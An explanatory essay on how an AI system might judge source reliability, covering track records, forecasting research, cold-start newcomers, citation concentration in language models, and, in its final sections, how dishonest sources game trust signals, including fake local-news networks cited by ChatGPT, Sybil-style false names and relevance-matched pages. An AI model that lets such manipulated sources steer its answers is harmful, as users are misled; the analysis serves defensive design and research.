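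A builder can also measure how much a rating depends on their choices by changing them and recalculating it. Sources A and B in the table on science and politics swap places when the share of science questions moves from 60% to 40%, so their order mostly reflects the builder's choice. A third source that was right 95% of the time on science and 90% on politics would beat both of them under every mixture. An honest builder would put that source first without ranking the other two against each other. This approach would leave more sources tied than most league tables do, and would make it harder to accuse the builder of favouritism.

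With this method, the weaker aim is still achievable for claims that somebody can eventually check, provided the builder publishes the thresholds and doesn't force every source into one list. It isn't achievable for the question of whether abortion is wrong. An AI can use the records of hospitals and statistics offices to say how many abortions took place in a country last year. It has no comparable record for the philosophers and clergy who disagree about whether abortion is wrong, and if it rated them anyway, the scores would reflect the views of whoever had decided which moral answers were correct.

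## Does accuracy on checkable questions carry over to the rest?

An AI can look up how many abortions took place last year, so it hardly needs the track records of the newspapers that reported the figure. Track records matter more when it can't check the answer, such as when a user asks whether a new tariff will reduce employment over the next ten years. But nobody can grade economists' predictions on that question yet, so their track records have to come from other questions.

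Long-range forecasts take years to settle, and many are too vague to score even then, as the grant-maker Open Philanthropy notes. Causal claims are hard to check because nobody can see, for example, what would have happened without a tariff. Moral questions may never have agreed answers. A source's track record on settled questions helps an AI decide whether to trust it on these other questions only if accuracy carries over from one to the other.

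### Whose record is it?

Suppose a newspaper's health reporter, who used to cover football, writes that a new drug slows dementia. An AI could judge the claim by the record of the newspaper, the health desk or the reporter, or by how often the paper's stories about drug trials turn out true. Statisticians call this choice the reference class problem. A narrower class usually fits the claim better but has fewer past claims to check.

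The AI can combine classes instead of picking one. If the newspaper is right 80% of the time, the AI can start the reporter with 40 imaginary results, 32 of them right. If the reporter then gets nine out of ten right, the estimate is 41/50, or 82%. With 90 right out of 100 instead, it is 122/140, or 87%. The builder can base the number 40 on how much reporters at the same paper differ in accuracy. If they are about equally accurate, the paper's record should count for more. But somebody still has to decide whether the football stories belong in the reporter's record.

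### From an outlet to a single article

According to *A Survey on Automatic Credibility Assessment Using Textual Credibility Signals* (2024), Ground News rates the bias and factuality of news stories based on the sources that covered them, without analysing the articles.

*Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026) worked in the opposite direction, trying to predict Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings of websites from samples of their articles. Some of the errors came from small samples. For example, Media Bias/Fact Check rates Fox News as low in credibility, but the only Fox article in the data was factual and neutral. A site that gets 60% of its stories right still publishes many accurate ones, so the article doesn't contradict the rating.

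Direct tests of how well an outlet's rating predicts the accuracy of a single article are hard to find, but forecasting is a close parallel. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used data from the Good Judgment Project, whose volunteers won a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence agency ran from 2011 to 2015. A forecaster's accuracy in one season correlated at 0.70 with their accuracy in the next, but at only 0.13 with the accuracy of a single forecast.

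Both figures can be true because the result of a single question depends heavily on luck. If one source is right 80% of the time and another 60%, and their mistakes are independent, there is a 32% chance on any one question that only the better source is right and a 12% chance that only the worse one is. Otherwise they tie. Over 100 questions, the better source will almost always get more right.

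The text of a single article may be better evidence of its accuracy than the source's track record. Karvetski and colleagues had a language model check forecasters' written explanations for 60 features of reasoning, such as the use of statistics about past events. A score based on these features predicted the accuracy of single forecasts better than the forecaster's previous results did, though the correlation was only 0.19. Human ratings of the explanations were less useful, partly because people gave longer explanations too much credit.

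### How much of a record to keep

When a source moves to a new subject, the simplest estimate of its accuracy there is

mean + correlation × (observed − mean)

The mean is the average source's accuracy, and "observed" is this source's record in its old field. The correlation measures how closely sources' accuracy in the old field matches their accuracy in the new one. With a mean of 70%, a record of 90% and a correlation of 0.3, the AI should expect

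70% + 0.3 × (90% − 70%) = 76%

Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it pulls the estimate towards the average. A report from this source would multiply the odds of a claim by 9 in its old field, but by only about 3 in the new one. By the same formula, a source with a 50% record should be right 64% of the time in the new field. The gap between the two sources falls from 40 points to 12, but the better source stays ahead.

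The formula assumes that the two fields are equally hard and that accuracy varies equally among sources in both. If the average source in the new field were right only 55% of the time, the first source's estimate would drop to 61%. A builder can measure the average and the correlation using sources with records in both fields, but nobody can measure either for questions that never get settled.

### How long forecasting skill lasts

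The correlation is easiest to measure when the questions stay similar and only the year changes. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* gives a correlation of 0.65 from one year to the next, close to what Karvetski and colleagues found. A correlation that high would raise the 76% in the example to 83%.

The project called the top 2% of its forecasters superforecasters, and roughly 70% of them kept that status the following year. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that they stayed highly accurate for two years, across hundreds of questions on many topics. But the project had put them into elite teams, which may have helped. If scores followed a bell curve, a correlation of 0.65 would by itself keep only about a quarter of them in the top 2%.

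Some evidence suggests that the skill is general. In laboratory tests described in *How generalizable is good judgment?*, superforecasters' judgements were at least as consistent and logically coherent as other people's. But coherent judgements can still be wrong, and *AIA Forecaster* (2025) warns that superforecasting ability in one domain doesn't necessarily transfer to others. The tournament's questions also stayed open for only weeks or months, so its results show little about forecasts for 2050.

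There is less evidence on causal questions. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes a study in which superforecasters and academic specialists estimated the effects of development programmes. Their best guesses were about equally accurate, but the superforecasters were better at giving ranges likely to contain the true effect. Good general forecasters may therefore deserve some weight on causal questions too. However, the study could only use programmes with measured effects, and most political arguments about cause and effect concern policies that nobody tested this way.

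### Tetlock's political experts

Philip Tetlock, the psychologist behind the Good Judgment Project, had earlier spent about 20 years testing people who made their living commenting or advising on politics and economics. According to the Journal of Accountancy, 284 of them answered 82,361 questions. Collins writes in *Expert Political Judgment* that they typically divided ten points among three outcomes, such as a government gaining strength, losing it or staying the same at the next election.

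Tetlock's study found that experts struggled to beat well-informed people from other fields and had trouble beating simple extrapolations from the past. The Journal of Accountancy summed this up as experts doing no better than dart-throwing monkeys, which Tetlock says the study did not show. But some individuals did consistently better than others. LeCompte, in *Expert Political Judgment*, a review of Tetlock's 2005 book, reports that people who did well on short-term forecasts also did well on longer ones and on subjects outside their expertise. Their accuracy therefore carried over to other questions better than their professional standing would suggest.

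Most of those forecasts covered five years or less. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, went back to some that covered up to 25. In 1988 and 1997, small groups of forecasters had estimated which countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons. The 1997 group also estimated which borders would change. These were the results, averaged over forecasts for 5, 10 and 25 years:

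| | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists' Brier score (lower is better) | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Other forecasters' Brier score | 0.057 | 0.092 |

The nuclear specialists were clearly better than the others, but the border specialists weren't. Errors about borders also grew about 2.5 times as fast over time as errors about nuclear weapons. An advantage on five-year forecasts may therefore suggest that expertise will still help on 25-year ones, but this comparison covers two subjects, and only 15 of the forecasters were nuclear specialists.

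The results also depended on which countries the researchers asked about. They chose about 21 plausible candidates for nuclear weapons each time and left out countries like Iceland and Fiji. If they had added about 180 countries to which anyone could safely have given a probability of zero, the scores would have been roughly 0.004 and 0.006. The specialists' lead would have looked trivial, even though their judgement about the difficult cases was no different.

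Tetlock and colleagues also had forecasts of nuclear war from 1997. The nuclear specialists put the chance of a war within ten years at 5%, and the other forecasters put it at 13%. No war happened, so the specialists scored better. But a war before 2007 would have reversed the ranking, with Brier scores of 0.85 for the specialists and 0.73 for the others. A good record on rare disasters may mostly show that none has happened yet. For the full century to 2097, the two groups gave almost the same chance of war, 40% and 42%, so knowing which group is more skilled doesn't help in choosing between their forecasts.

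### Testing Cooke's weights on hidden questions

Cooke's classical model relies on accuracy carrying over, because it weights experts by their performance on test questions and applies those weights to questions without known answers. Researchers rarely learn those answers later, so Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, held out some of the test questions to check the weights. For each of 33 studies, they calculated the weights from 80% of the test questions, used them to predict the answers to the other 20%, and repeated this for every possible split.

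The weighted forecasts beat forecasts that counted every expert equally in 26 of the 33 studies. If the weights made no difference, a result at least that good would happen by chance only once in a thousand times. On Cooke's combined score for calibration and information, the weighted forecasts typically did 3.4 times as well as the equal-weight ones on the questions used to set the weights, but only 1.4 times as well on hidden questions. The weighted forecasts gave much narrower ranges but were somewhat less well calibrated. In the San Diego study, the weights made the forecasts worse however many questions the researchers used to set them.

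Earlier tests gave mixed results. Robert Clemen found that the weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be luck. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies but none when they expanded the set to 40. These critics tested the weights by hiding one question at a time, which Cooke argues biases the results against them. Suppose one expert says a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads, another says 20%, and half the tosses land heads. The two experts deserve equal weight. But if a researcher hides one tail, the remaining tosses favour the first expert by 4 to 1, and the combined forecast gives the hidden tail a chance of only 32% instead of 50%. The same happens in reverse when the researcher hides a head.

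Cooke explained in a reply why those tests might understate the benefit. Colson and Cooke used the model's own scoring method, which critics could still object to. Another team, Eggstaff and colleagues, instead checked whose middle estimate came closer to the truth, and the weighted forecast won in 74% of 75 million predictions. Those predictions reused the same 62 studies many times, so they are much weaker evidence than 75 million independent predictions would be.

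Colson and Cooke report in *Expert Elicitation* that fewer than a third of the individual experts in the 33 studies were well calibrated, which is a good reason to give some experts more weight than others. These tests show that accuracy carries over from some checkable questions to others in the same field. But every hidden question had a known answer, so the tests don't show how well accuracy carries over to questions that nobody can check.

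### Experts outside their field

Linus Pauling won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry. He later claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer, but researchers who tested the treatment didn't find the effects he had promised. An AI that gave Pauling a single score for all of science would probably have trusted him about vitamin C.

*Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne, 2018) is about experts who pass judgement in a field where they lack the necessary evidence or skills. This can go unnoticed because many questions belong to several fields. For example, judging whether a vaccine mandate reduced hospital admissions takes knowledge of medicine, statistics and how people respond to laws.

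Ballantyne considers three defences a trespasser might offer:

- The other field has nothing relevant to add.
- The trespasser's own evidence already settles the question.
- The trespasser's skills carry over.

He thinks the first two are seldom justified, since outsiders are bad at judging a field's worth and the evidence on ongoing disputes is rarely conclusive. The third depends on how similar the fields are. In one experiment, boys who had learned how water bends light adjusted faster when an underwater target moved to a new depth. But in another study, Brazilian children who could do sums while selling food in the street couldn't solve similar ones on paper at school. Even a small change of setting can stop people from applying a real skill, and a trespasser has no record in the new field to show that they can still apply theirs.

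Tetlock's results complicate this argument, because his outsiders often did about as well as the specialists. Trespassing seems most dangerous in fields like medicine, where specialists have evidence that outsiders lack. In *Mind the guardrails*, Levy and Varley argue that trespassers have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers recognise, but must also know when and to whom to defer. In *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, Noahpinion objects that somebody has to decide which experts have authority over a question, and that Ballantyne overlooks the benefits outsiders can bring.

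An AI can use the shrinkage formula with a correlation measured for the two fields involved, without deciding which experts have authority over a question. A chemist's record would then count for more on biochemistry than on economics. The AI can also tell users when an expert is speaking outside their field. *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony* (Satta, 2022) discusses the philosopher Mikkel Gerken, who wants experts to give this warning themselves when listeners might otherwise take their words for expert testimony.

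### The best guide, or a misleading one?

People who favour track records can accept all these limits and still argue that nothing better is available. An AI has to weigh conflicting experts, and even with a correlation of 0.3, the source that is more accurate on checkable questions is more likely to be more accurate on the rest. Fame is a poor substitute for a track record, since LeCompte reports that the forecasters who appeared most in the media tended to be more overconfident.

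Critics reply that the correlation could be zero or negative on the subjects where trust matters most. A newspaper might report sport and weather accurately but slant its coverage of the mining company that owns it. Its good record on sport would make the slanted stories more believable, and a dishonest owner might build up the record for that purpose. If newspapers like this were common, the correlation between accuracy on sport and accuracy on mining might be −0.3, and a 90% record on sport should lower the estimate for mining to 64%.

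A builder can test part of this dispute by collecting questions that experts were arguing about in 2016 and that later events have settled, then checking whether the sources with the best records in 2016 were right more often. Questions about companies that own newspapers could form a separate group. This test would measure the correlation for disputed questions directly, although settled disputes may be easier than those still open.

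Using track records seems justified for forecasts a few years ahead and for causal questions whose answers somebody will eventually measure, provided the AI discounts the records enough. The critics are right that records shouldn't count for forecasts about the next century or for moral disputes, because nobody has measured a correlation between accuracy on those and accuracy on checkable questions. If an economist has been right about inflation 90% of the time, an AI should give them some extra weight on unemployment three years from now, but none on whether inequality is unjust.

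## New and little-known sources

An economist who has usually been right about inflation has a record, even if an AI discounts it, but a newsletter that started last month has no checked claims or only a handful. This lack of a record is called the cold start, and it matters mainly because many sources never get the chance to build one.

### Why a newcomer can stay unknown

Suppose an AI starts every source with two imaginary right answers and two imaginary wrong ones. A new source that has been right three times out of three then scores 5/7, or 0.71. An established outlet that has been right 180 times out of 200 scores 182/204, or 0.89.

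It makes sense for the AI to rely on the established outlet for the next question, but it knows much less about the newcomer. Its estimate of reliability has a standard deviation of 0.16 for the newcomer and 0.02 for the outlet, and there is about a 13% chance that the newcomer is more reliable. The newcomer would need 12 more right answers in a row to move ahead of the outlet.

A new source may never get used. If a system consults only its top few sources, as RA-RAG does, and updates only the scores of those it uses, the new source's score stays at 0.71 however good it is, unless the sources above it get much worse.

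The problem is milder if the AI can mark claims without relying on them, as Hedge and automated trackers do. But checking costs money, so a builder would probably start with the big outlets.

### How small leads grow

In 1968 the sociologist Robert Merton described how famous scientists get more credit than unknown ones for similar work. He called this the Matthew effect, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew about giving more to those who already have plenty.

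In a model that network scientists call preferential attachment, sources with more citations are more likely to be cited again. Suppose two equally good newsletters have one citation each, and each new writer cites one of them with a probability equal to its share of the citations so far. The first writer is equally likely to pick either. The newsletter they pick then has a two-thirds chance of getting the next citation and a 75% chance of finishing ahead in the long run. Half the time, one newsletter ends up with at least three times as many citations as the other.

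Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) tested this kind of process on real people in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. On their website, the Music Lab, 14,341 participants could listen to unknown songs, rate them and download them. Some participants saw only the songs. The others were split into eight groups and could also see how often earlier members of their own group had downloaded each song. All eight groups started with the same songs and no downloads, so any differences between their download counts came from chance and from people following one another.

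When listeners could see the download counts, the hits were bigger but harder to predict. Salganik and colleagues found that the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest. If sources behave like songs, an AI can learn something from popularity about the very best and the very worst, but little about the many in between.

Researchers have disagreed about whether search engines make this worse. Cho and Roy (2004), in *Impact Of Search Engines On Page Popularity*, argued that they do, because they put popular pages first, and those pages then get more visitors and links while new pages go unseen. Cho and Roy studied real web data, estimated how much longer new pages take to find an audience as a result, and called the possible effect on the discovery of new pages "immensely worrisome".

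Santo Fortunato and three colleagues disputed this in 2006. They found that popular sites received far less traffic than the rich-get-richer account predicted, which they attributed to people searching for very different things. A search for "bees" may lead everyone to the same few sites, but few pages compete for "beekeeping courses near Leipzig", so a small site can come first. Both sides may be right about different searches, in which case a new source has its best chance on narrow questions.

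### Which papers models cite

When language models suggest scientific papers, they strongly favour highly cited ones. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) checked references from ten models and counted the citations of the papers that existed. The median ranged from 359 to 1,132 citations, depending on the model, compared with medians of 50 to 100 for the fields themselves. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which models also favoured prestigious venues, recent work and short titles.

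A builder might hope to fix this by hiding the signs of fame. Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues tried that in *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026), using 120 real papers on a machine learning technique. They kept the titles and abstracts, replaced the authors' names with invented ones, shuffled the years, and hid the venues and citation counts. Eleven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each wrote 120 short pieces. For each piece, the model saw 30 papers chosen at random and could cite at most ten.

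The models still favoured some papers over others. Depending on the model, the 12 most-cited papers got 23% to 30% of the citations, compared with 15.6% expected by chance. Each model also never cited between two and 20 of the papers, despite seeing each one about 30 times. The models largely favoured the same papers, so using several companies' models would not solve the problem. Even the best combination left more than half of the excess concentration.

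The preference came mainly from the papers' topics. Models favoured work on core methods and theory over applications such as 3D object detection. Rewording the titles and abstracts barely changed GPT-5 mini's choices.

Eight human experts saw some of the same lists and showed no such shared preference. But one of them completed 41 of the 53 lists, so this is weak evidence about experts in general. The experiment also left out both classics and truly unknown work, because every paper in it had between 50 and 500 real citations.

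The limit of ten citations mattered. In trial runs without it, the models cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers and showed no detectable favouritism. An AI that consults more sources will therefore spread its attention more evenly, though a user may not want to read an answer with 25 citations.

### Which outlets AI systems cite

Regulators measure how concentrated a market is by squaring each competitor's percentage share and adding the results. Four outlets with 25% each give 2,500. If one has 55% and the others have 15% each, the total is 3,700, about 1.5 times as high.

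*Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (Carragher, 2026) uses this measure to compare the news sites AI systems cite with the ones people visit. In the median country, citations were more concentrated than visits for all five systems in the main comparison, from 1.23 times as concentrated for Grok to 2.08 times for Gemini. The systems also agreed with one another more than their shared preference for popular sites would explain. The outlet they cited most was the most visited one in only 21 of 76 countries, so they don't simply favour the outlets people visit most.

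Carragher acknowledges that some of this may be unavoidable, because an AI answer has room for only a few sources. The questions also came from a commercial collection weighted towards English and the United States.

AI companies' models differ a lot in how much they concentrate their news citations on a few sources. According to *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025), the 20 most-cited news sources received 67.3% of the news citations from OpenAI's models, but only 31.9% from Google's and 28.5% from Perplexity's. Reuters alone received 22.8% of OpenAI's news citations.

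Other research seems to point the opposite way. In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran 11,500 queries through Google's ordinary search, the AI Overviews shown above its results, and Gemini. The top source was one of the world's 1,000 most popular websites for 52.7% of ordinary searches, 40.0% of AI Overviews and 32.6% of Gemini's answers. In *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025) found that 27% of the sites used by AI Overviews were not among Google's first 100 results.

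The two sets of findings are compatible. Carragher looked only at news and compared citations with visits, whereas the other two studies covered all kinds of questions and compared AI systems with a search engine. A system can also cite thousands of obscure sites once each while citing a few others constantly. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), 25 websites received 30% of ChatGPT's citations, but 83% of the sites it cited appeared no more than twice. A little-known site gains some readers from one or two citations, but the AI still has almost no record to judge it by.

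An AI's use of more obscure sites doesn't always reflect a judgement about quality. Grossman and colleagues found that Gemini never cited 21 popular publishers, including the *New York Times*, CNN and the BBC, because they block the program Google uses to collect text for it. Gemini may sometimes have cited smaller sites instead. On questions about politicians, 15.0% of the rated sources Gemini used had a medium or low credibility rating from Media Bias/Fact Check, compared with 10.6% for ordinary search.

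### Sudden changes

An AI system can also drop a source quickly. When Kirsten and colleagues repeated their queries after about two months, only 18% of the pages in AI Overviews were the same, compared with 45% for ordinary Google results.

Companies that sell tracking tools to marketers report larger swings, though their data is weaker evidence than published research. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT's Most-Cited Sites Tilt Toward Primary Sources, Data Shows* reports figures from one of these companies, Ahrefs, for American users between March and September 2026. The share of ChatGPT's answers that cited Reddit fell from 19.1% to 2.3%, and the share citing Wikipedia fell from 14.1% to 2.9%. The medical database PubMed rose from 64th to fourth among the most-cited sites, while WebMD, which explains medical research to the public, fell from 18th to 79th. Ahrefs found changes in the same direction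 among only the questions it had tracked in both months.

The fivefold drop in Wikipedia's citations over six months almost certainly came from a change in the system, not in Wikipedia's accuracy. The change may have been an improvement, since PubMed is closer to the original research than WebMD is. But a source that loses most of its readers this way has no rule to read and no decision to appeal. *ChatGPT citation drops look like unannounced Google core updates* (Crowe, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's citations to major publishers fell by up to 90% while their Google rankings held steady.

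Commercial agreements may also affect which sources an AI cites. Infobae's *Un análisis revela que ChatGPT cita cada vez menos a Reddit* (2026) reports that publishers with licensing deals with OpenAI received 7.5% of citations among the top 200 sites in March, 15.8% in July and 12.5% in late September. The figures don't show that the deals caused the rise. If the deals did cause it, a small newsletter without one would be at a disadvantage however accurate it was.

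### Local, non-English and specialist sources

For *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), Suzgun, Shen and colleagues asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions in February 2026, based on same-day reports from six regional BBC services. The chatbots answered 79% of the Hindi questions correctly, compared with 89% to 91% for the other services. They wrote fluent Hindi, but when answering Hindi questions they cited the English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet.

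One question depended on a BBC Hindi report that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors. The model instead used English sources, which give 10–12%. The researchers marked its answer wrong because it didn't match the report, though the example doesn't establish which figure is right. Overall, more than 70% of the errors came from finding the wrong source or none at all.

Language can also affect which documents a system cites after it has found them. *Linguistic Nepotism* (Ki, Carpuat and colleagues, 2025) tested six open models with documents in eight languages. For English questions, the models were more likely to cite English documents, sometimes over more relevant ones in other languages.

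If a builder told the AI to favour sources in the language of the question, this would probably help Russian state media as well as honest Hindi newspapers. Carragher found that when people asked in a country's own language, state-controlled outlets received 16.7% of the citations to that country's news sites, compared with 6.0% when they asked in English. Russia and China accounted for most of the difference.

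AI assistants often cite official websites instead of local papers. Press Gazette's *AI answer engines bypass local news outlets going straight to official sources* describes a test in which Searchable, a company that helps businesses appear in AI answers, asked five AI assistants about 100 British towns and cities. Wales Online, in 18th place, was the only local title among the 20 news sources that ChatGPT cited most. Police websites appeared in 95.9% of answers to questions about crime. The police are a good source for the number of burglaries in a town, but a poor one for complaints about the police, which the local paper may be the only outlet to investigate.

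Specialist sources seem to do better. According to The Decoder's *One in four quotes in AI chatbot responses comes from journalism*, an analysis by the public relations company Muck Rack found that AI systems cite trade publications particularly often. This fits Fortunato's argument, because trade magazines cover narrow questions that few other sites do.

### Trying uncertain sources on purpose

An AI can address the cold start most directly by consulting some sources specifically because it knows little about them. Statisticians call this exploration and compare it to choosing between slot machines, where a gambler can learn how well a machine pays only by playing it.

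One method, the upper-confidence rule, ranks each source by how good it might be. A simple version adds two standard deviations to each source's estimate. The newcomer scores 0.71 + 2 × 0.16, or 1.03, and the established outlet scores 0.89 + 2 × 0.02, or 0.93, so the AI consults the newcomer next. Scores can exceed 1 because they are used only to rank the sources.

Another method, Thompson sampling, picks a plausible reliability at random for each source from the curve that describes what the AI knows about that source. The AI then consults the source with the higher number. In one round the numbers might be 0.81 for the newcomer and 0.90 for the outlet, so the AI would consult the outlet. In another they might be 0.94 and 0.88, so it would consult the newcomer. Over many draws, the newcomer gets the higher number about 13% of the time, which is also the chance that it is more reliable than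 the outlet.

This is how one more answer from the newcomer would affect both methods:

| | Newcomer's estimate | Upper-confidence score (outlet: 0.94) | Chance of use under Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.71 | 1.03 | 13% |
| If the answer is right | 0.75 | 1.04 | 17% |
| If the answer is wrong | 0.63 | 0.95 | 3% |

Under this upper-confidence rule, the newcomer narrowly keeps its place after one mistake but loses it after two in a row. Standard versions of the rule slowly increase the bonus for unused sources, so the newcomer would eventually get another chance.

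These experiments give users more wrong answers at first. Each time the AI relies on this newcomer instead of the outlet, its chance of being right falls by about 18 percentage points. If a thousand similar newcomers each answered ten questions, users would receive roughly 1,800 extra wrong answers. If one of those newcomers turned out to be right 95% of the time, using it instead of the outlet for a million questions would prevent about 60,000 errors. That benefit would come later, though, and might not go to the users who got the wrong answers.

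With Thompson sampling, two people who ask the same question may also get different answers purely by chance. *Shuffling a Stacked Deck* (Pandey, Roy and colleagues, 2005) similarly proposes that search engines mix some randomness into their rankings so that new pages can attract visitors.

An AI can avoid most of the risk of trying a new source by testing it privately. It could answer the user from an established source, record what the new one said about the same question, and score both once the correct answer is known. This works for a forecast of tomorrow's rain, but not when the AI learns whether an answer was right only from users who acted on it, such as people who followed a recipe or repaired a boiler.

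Exploration doesn't require anyone to decide which new sources look promising, but a builder still has to choose how large the bonus should be and which questions are safe to experiment on. Most people would probably accept a few extra mistakes about film release dates, but not about drug doses.

### Borrowed records and vouching

Another remedy is to give a new source a starting record based on how accurate similar sources have been. If local newspapers are right 85% of the time and anonymous blogs 55%, the AI could start a new local newspaper with 17 imaginary right answers and three wrong ones, and a new blog with 11 right and nine wrong. If each then gets three out of three right, the newspaper scores 0.87 and the blog 0.61.

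Users benefit straight away, because the average for a type of source is usually a better first guess than 50%. This puts unusual sources, such as a retired judge's careful anonymous blog, at a disadvantage, which shrinks as their record grows. If both sources are right in 90 of their first 100 checked claims, the gap between their scores falls to five percentage points. But if the AI stops consulting the blog when its score is 0.61, the blog will never build up a record of 100 checked claims.

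Someone also has to define the types of source. If the types include "Hindi website" or "site with a conservative owner", the AI will trust a good new source less because of mistakes made by other sources of the same type. A builder can limit this by publishing the types and testing whether they improve predictions.

A newcomer's score can also rise when a single source vouches for it. Suppose the established outlet does so, and the AI adds ten imaginary results to the newcomer's record at about the outlet's own rate, nine right and one wrong. The newcomer's score rises from 0.71 to 0.82. To discourage careless vouching, the AI could also count the newcomer's next 20 results towards the outlet's record. If only ten of those were right, the outlet's score would fall from 0.89 to 0.86.

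When an AI trusts a new source because an established outlet vouches for it, users rely on a source that the AI has barely tested. The outlet may know the newcomer's staff and methods, which is real evidence, but it may also prefer people who share its views. Someone who starts a newsletter to criticise the established outlets will find it hard to get any of them to vouch for it. The builder also has to choose which sources may vouch for others, which is much like picking TrustRank's starting pages.

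### Why cheap identities cost honest newcomers

All these remedies try to treat newcomers better, but *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) showed why there is a limit to how well anyone can treat them. If people can easily take a new name, a cheat can drop a bad reputation and come back as a newcomer, so newcomers have to be treated badly enough to deter cheats from doing this.

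Suppose a website earns £100 from an honest story and £150 from a sensational false one, and the AI always discovers the lie afterwards. If the AI treats new sites the same as old ones, the owner can publish a false story, abandon the site and open another, gaining an extra £50 each time. Now suppose the AI sends new sites so few readers that each loses £60 before it earns full trust. Starting again then costs more than the extra £50 from lying, so the owner does better to stay honest. But every honest newcomer also loses £60, which Friedman and Resnick call "paying dues".

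Friedman and Resnick modeled a large number of people who meet in random pairs and choose whether to cooperate. These people can change their names at any time, eventually leave, and occasionally make mistakes. Friedman and Resnick proved that under these conditions, no equilibrium produces significantly more cooperation than one in which newcomers accept worse treatment until they have built a good record.

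Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) describes a test in which the American broadcaster NPR asked ChatGPT about close races for the US House of Representatives. In about half its answers, ChatGPT cited a network of sites made to look like local newspapers. One of them, the Kalamazoo Beacon, had published 16 stories, all about the same Democratic candidate. NPR couldn't find out who ran the sites, and whoever does could replace them very cheaply with sites under new names. Cheap new names also let one person run many supposedly separate sources at once, which is called a Sybil attack.

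Instead of dues, a newcomer could pay a deposit, which it would get back unless it published falsehoods. The AI's builder would trust it from the start, so users wouldn't lose an honest newcomer's early work. But if a false story earns £5,000 and the AI catches half of such stories, the deposit has to exceed £10,000 to make lying unprofitable. A village newsletter couldn't afford that, but a political campaign easily could, and might consider it a fair price for influencing an election. Somebody would also have to decide which stories were false before keeping anyone's money, and would face all the arguments that NewsGuard's raters already face.

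Friedman and Resnick saw the same weakness in entry fees, which keep out honest people who would earn too little to recover them. They also suggested giving each person a single free pseudonym that could never be replaced. A cheat could not start again under a new name, so honest newcomers wouldn't have to accept worse treatment at first. With the right encryption, the authority that issued the names would not know which name belonged to whom. This protects an anonymous blogger better than a public register of owners would, but everyone has to trust the authority to give each person only one name.

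The theorem applies when others have to take a newcomer's good behaviour on trust. An AI can often check a claim for itself, and then it doesn't matter whether the source is new or has changed its name. If a month-old newsletter publishes the council minutes behind its story, the AI can check them against the council's copy and use the story that day. If the story rests on an unnamed councillor, the newsletter will first have to build a record of accurate reporting.

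## Sources that game the trust signals

Once a rule for trusting sources affects who gets read, dishonest sources have a reason to study it. A newsletter can build a record that the AI trusts by reporting accurately, or by finding out what the AI counts as accuracy and producing that with as little effort as possible.

### Why a useful signal stops working

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns tend to break down once governments use them to control the economy. People now apply Goodhart's law to almost any measure that becomes a target. Suppose 80% of honest news sites and 20% of dishonest ones publish a page of corrections. Finding such a page quadruples the odds that a site is honest. If AI systems begin to reward the page and the share of dishonest sites with one rises to 80%, finding it no longer changes those odds.

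Computer scientists call this problem strategic classification. They assume that sources know the rule and will change whatever it measures if the change costs less than approval is worth. Suppose approval is worth £10,000 to a site, the cut-off is 60 points, and each faked point costs £1,000. Any site that deserves between 50 and 60 points can then profit by faking the rest. The builder could raise the cut-off to 70, which would keep out every site that deserves less than 60. But an honest site that deserves 65 would then have to spend £5,000 on faking five points to keep its approval.

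A trust signal stays reliable longer if it is harder for dishonest sources to earn than for honest ones. Some attempts to score well also help readers, as when a site can pass a test only by correcting its mistakes. Many of the 2,000 sites that NewsGuard says changed their practices may have improved in this way.

### Agreement, identity, records and relevance

Agreement between sources fails as a trust signal when one party publishes under several names, because an AI may count the copies as independent evidence. Repetition may sway current models even without the extra names, since printing the same table twice changed their answers in Schuster and colleagues' experiment.

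A source can fake its identity by imitating a more trusted kind of source. Models tend to give more weight to newspapers than to private individuals, so a campaign gains by looking like a newspaper, and a plausible local name and a neutral tone are easy to adopt.

A source can build up its track record with easy claims. If a site publishes 190 correct weather reports and sports results along with ten false stories about an election, Jøsang and Ismail's rule puts its reliability at about 95%. An AI that keeps one score per site would then multiply the odds that each false story is true by 17.

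Relevance is the easiest trust signal to fake. A retrieval system looks for text that closely matches the question, whether or not the text is true, and anyone can write a page to match a question they expect people to ask.

### Douceur's argument about false names

Douceur (2002), in *The Sybil Attack*, explained why Sybil attacks are so hard to prevent. He considered computers that interact only through messages, with no trusted authority to confirm that each name belongs to a different computer. The only way to show that two names belong to different computers is then to require something that one computer couldn't do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles at the same time.

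Douceur proved that such tests have serious limits:

- An attacker with 100 times the resources of the weakest honest participant can pass under 100 names.
- Unless everyone takes the test at the same moment, even a weak attacker can pass it again and again under new names.
- If members can admit newcomers by vouching for them, a large enough group of attackers can admit any number of fakes.
- If honest members don't coordinate when they test newcomers, one weak attacker can get different members to vouch for different names. With 1,000 honest members and ten vouchers needed for each name, the attacker gets 100 names.

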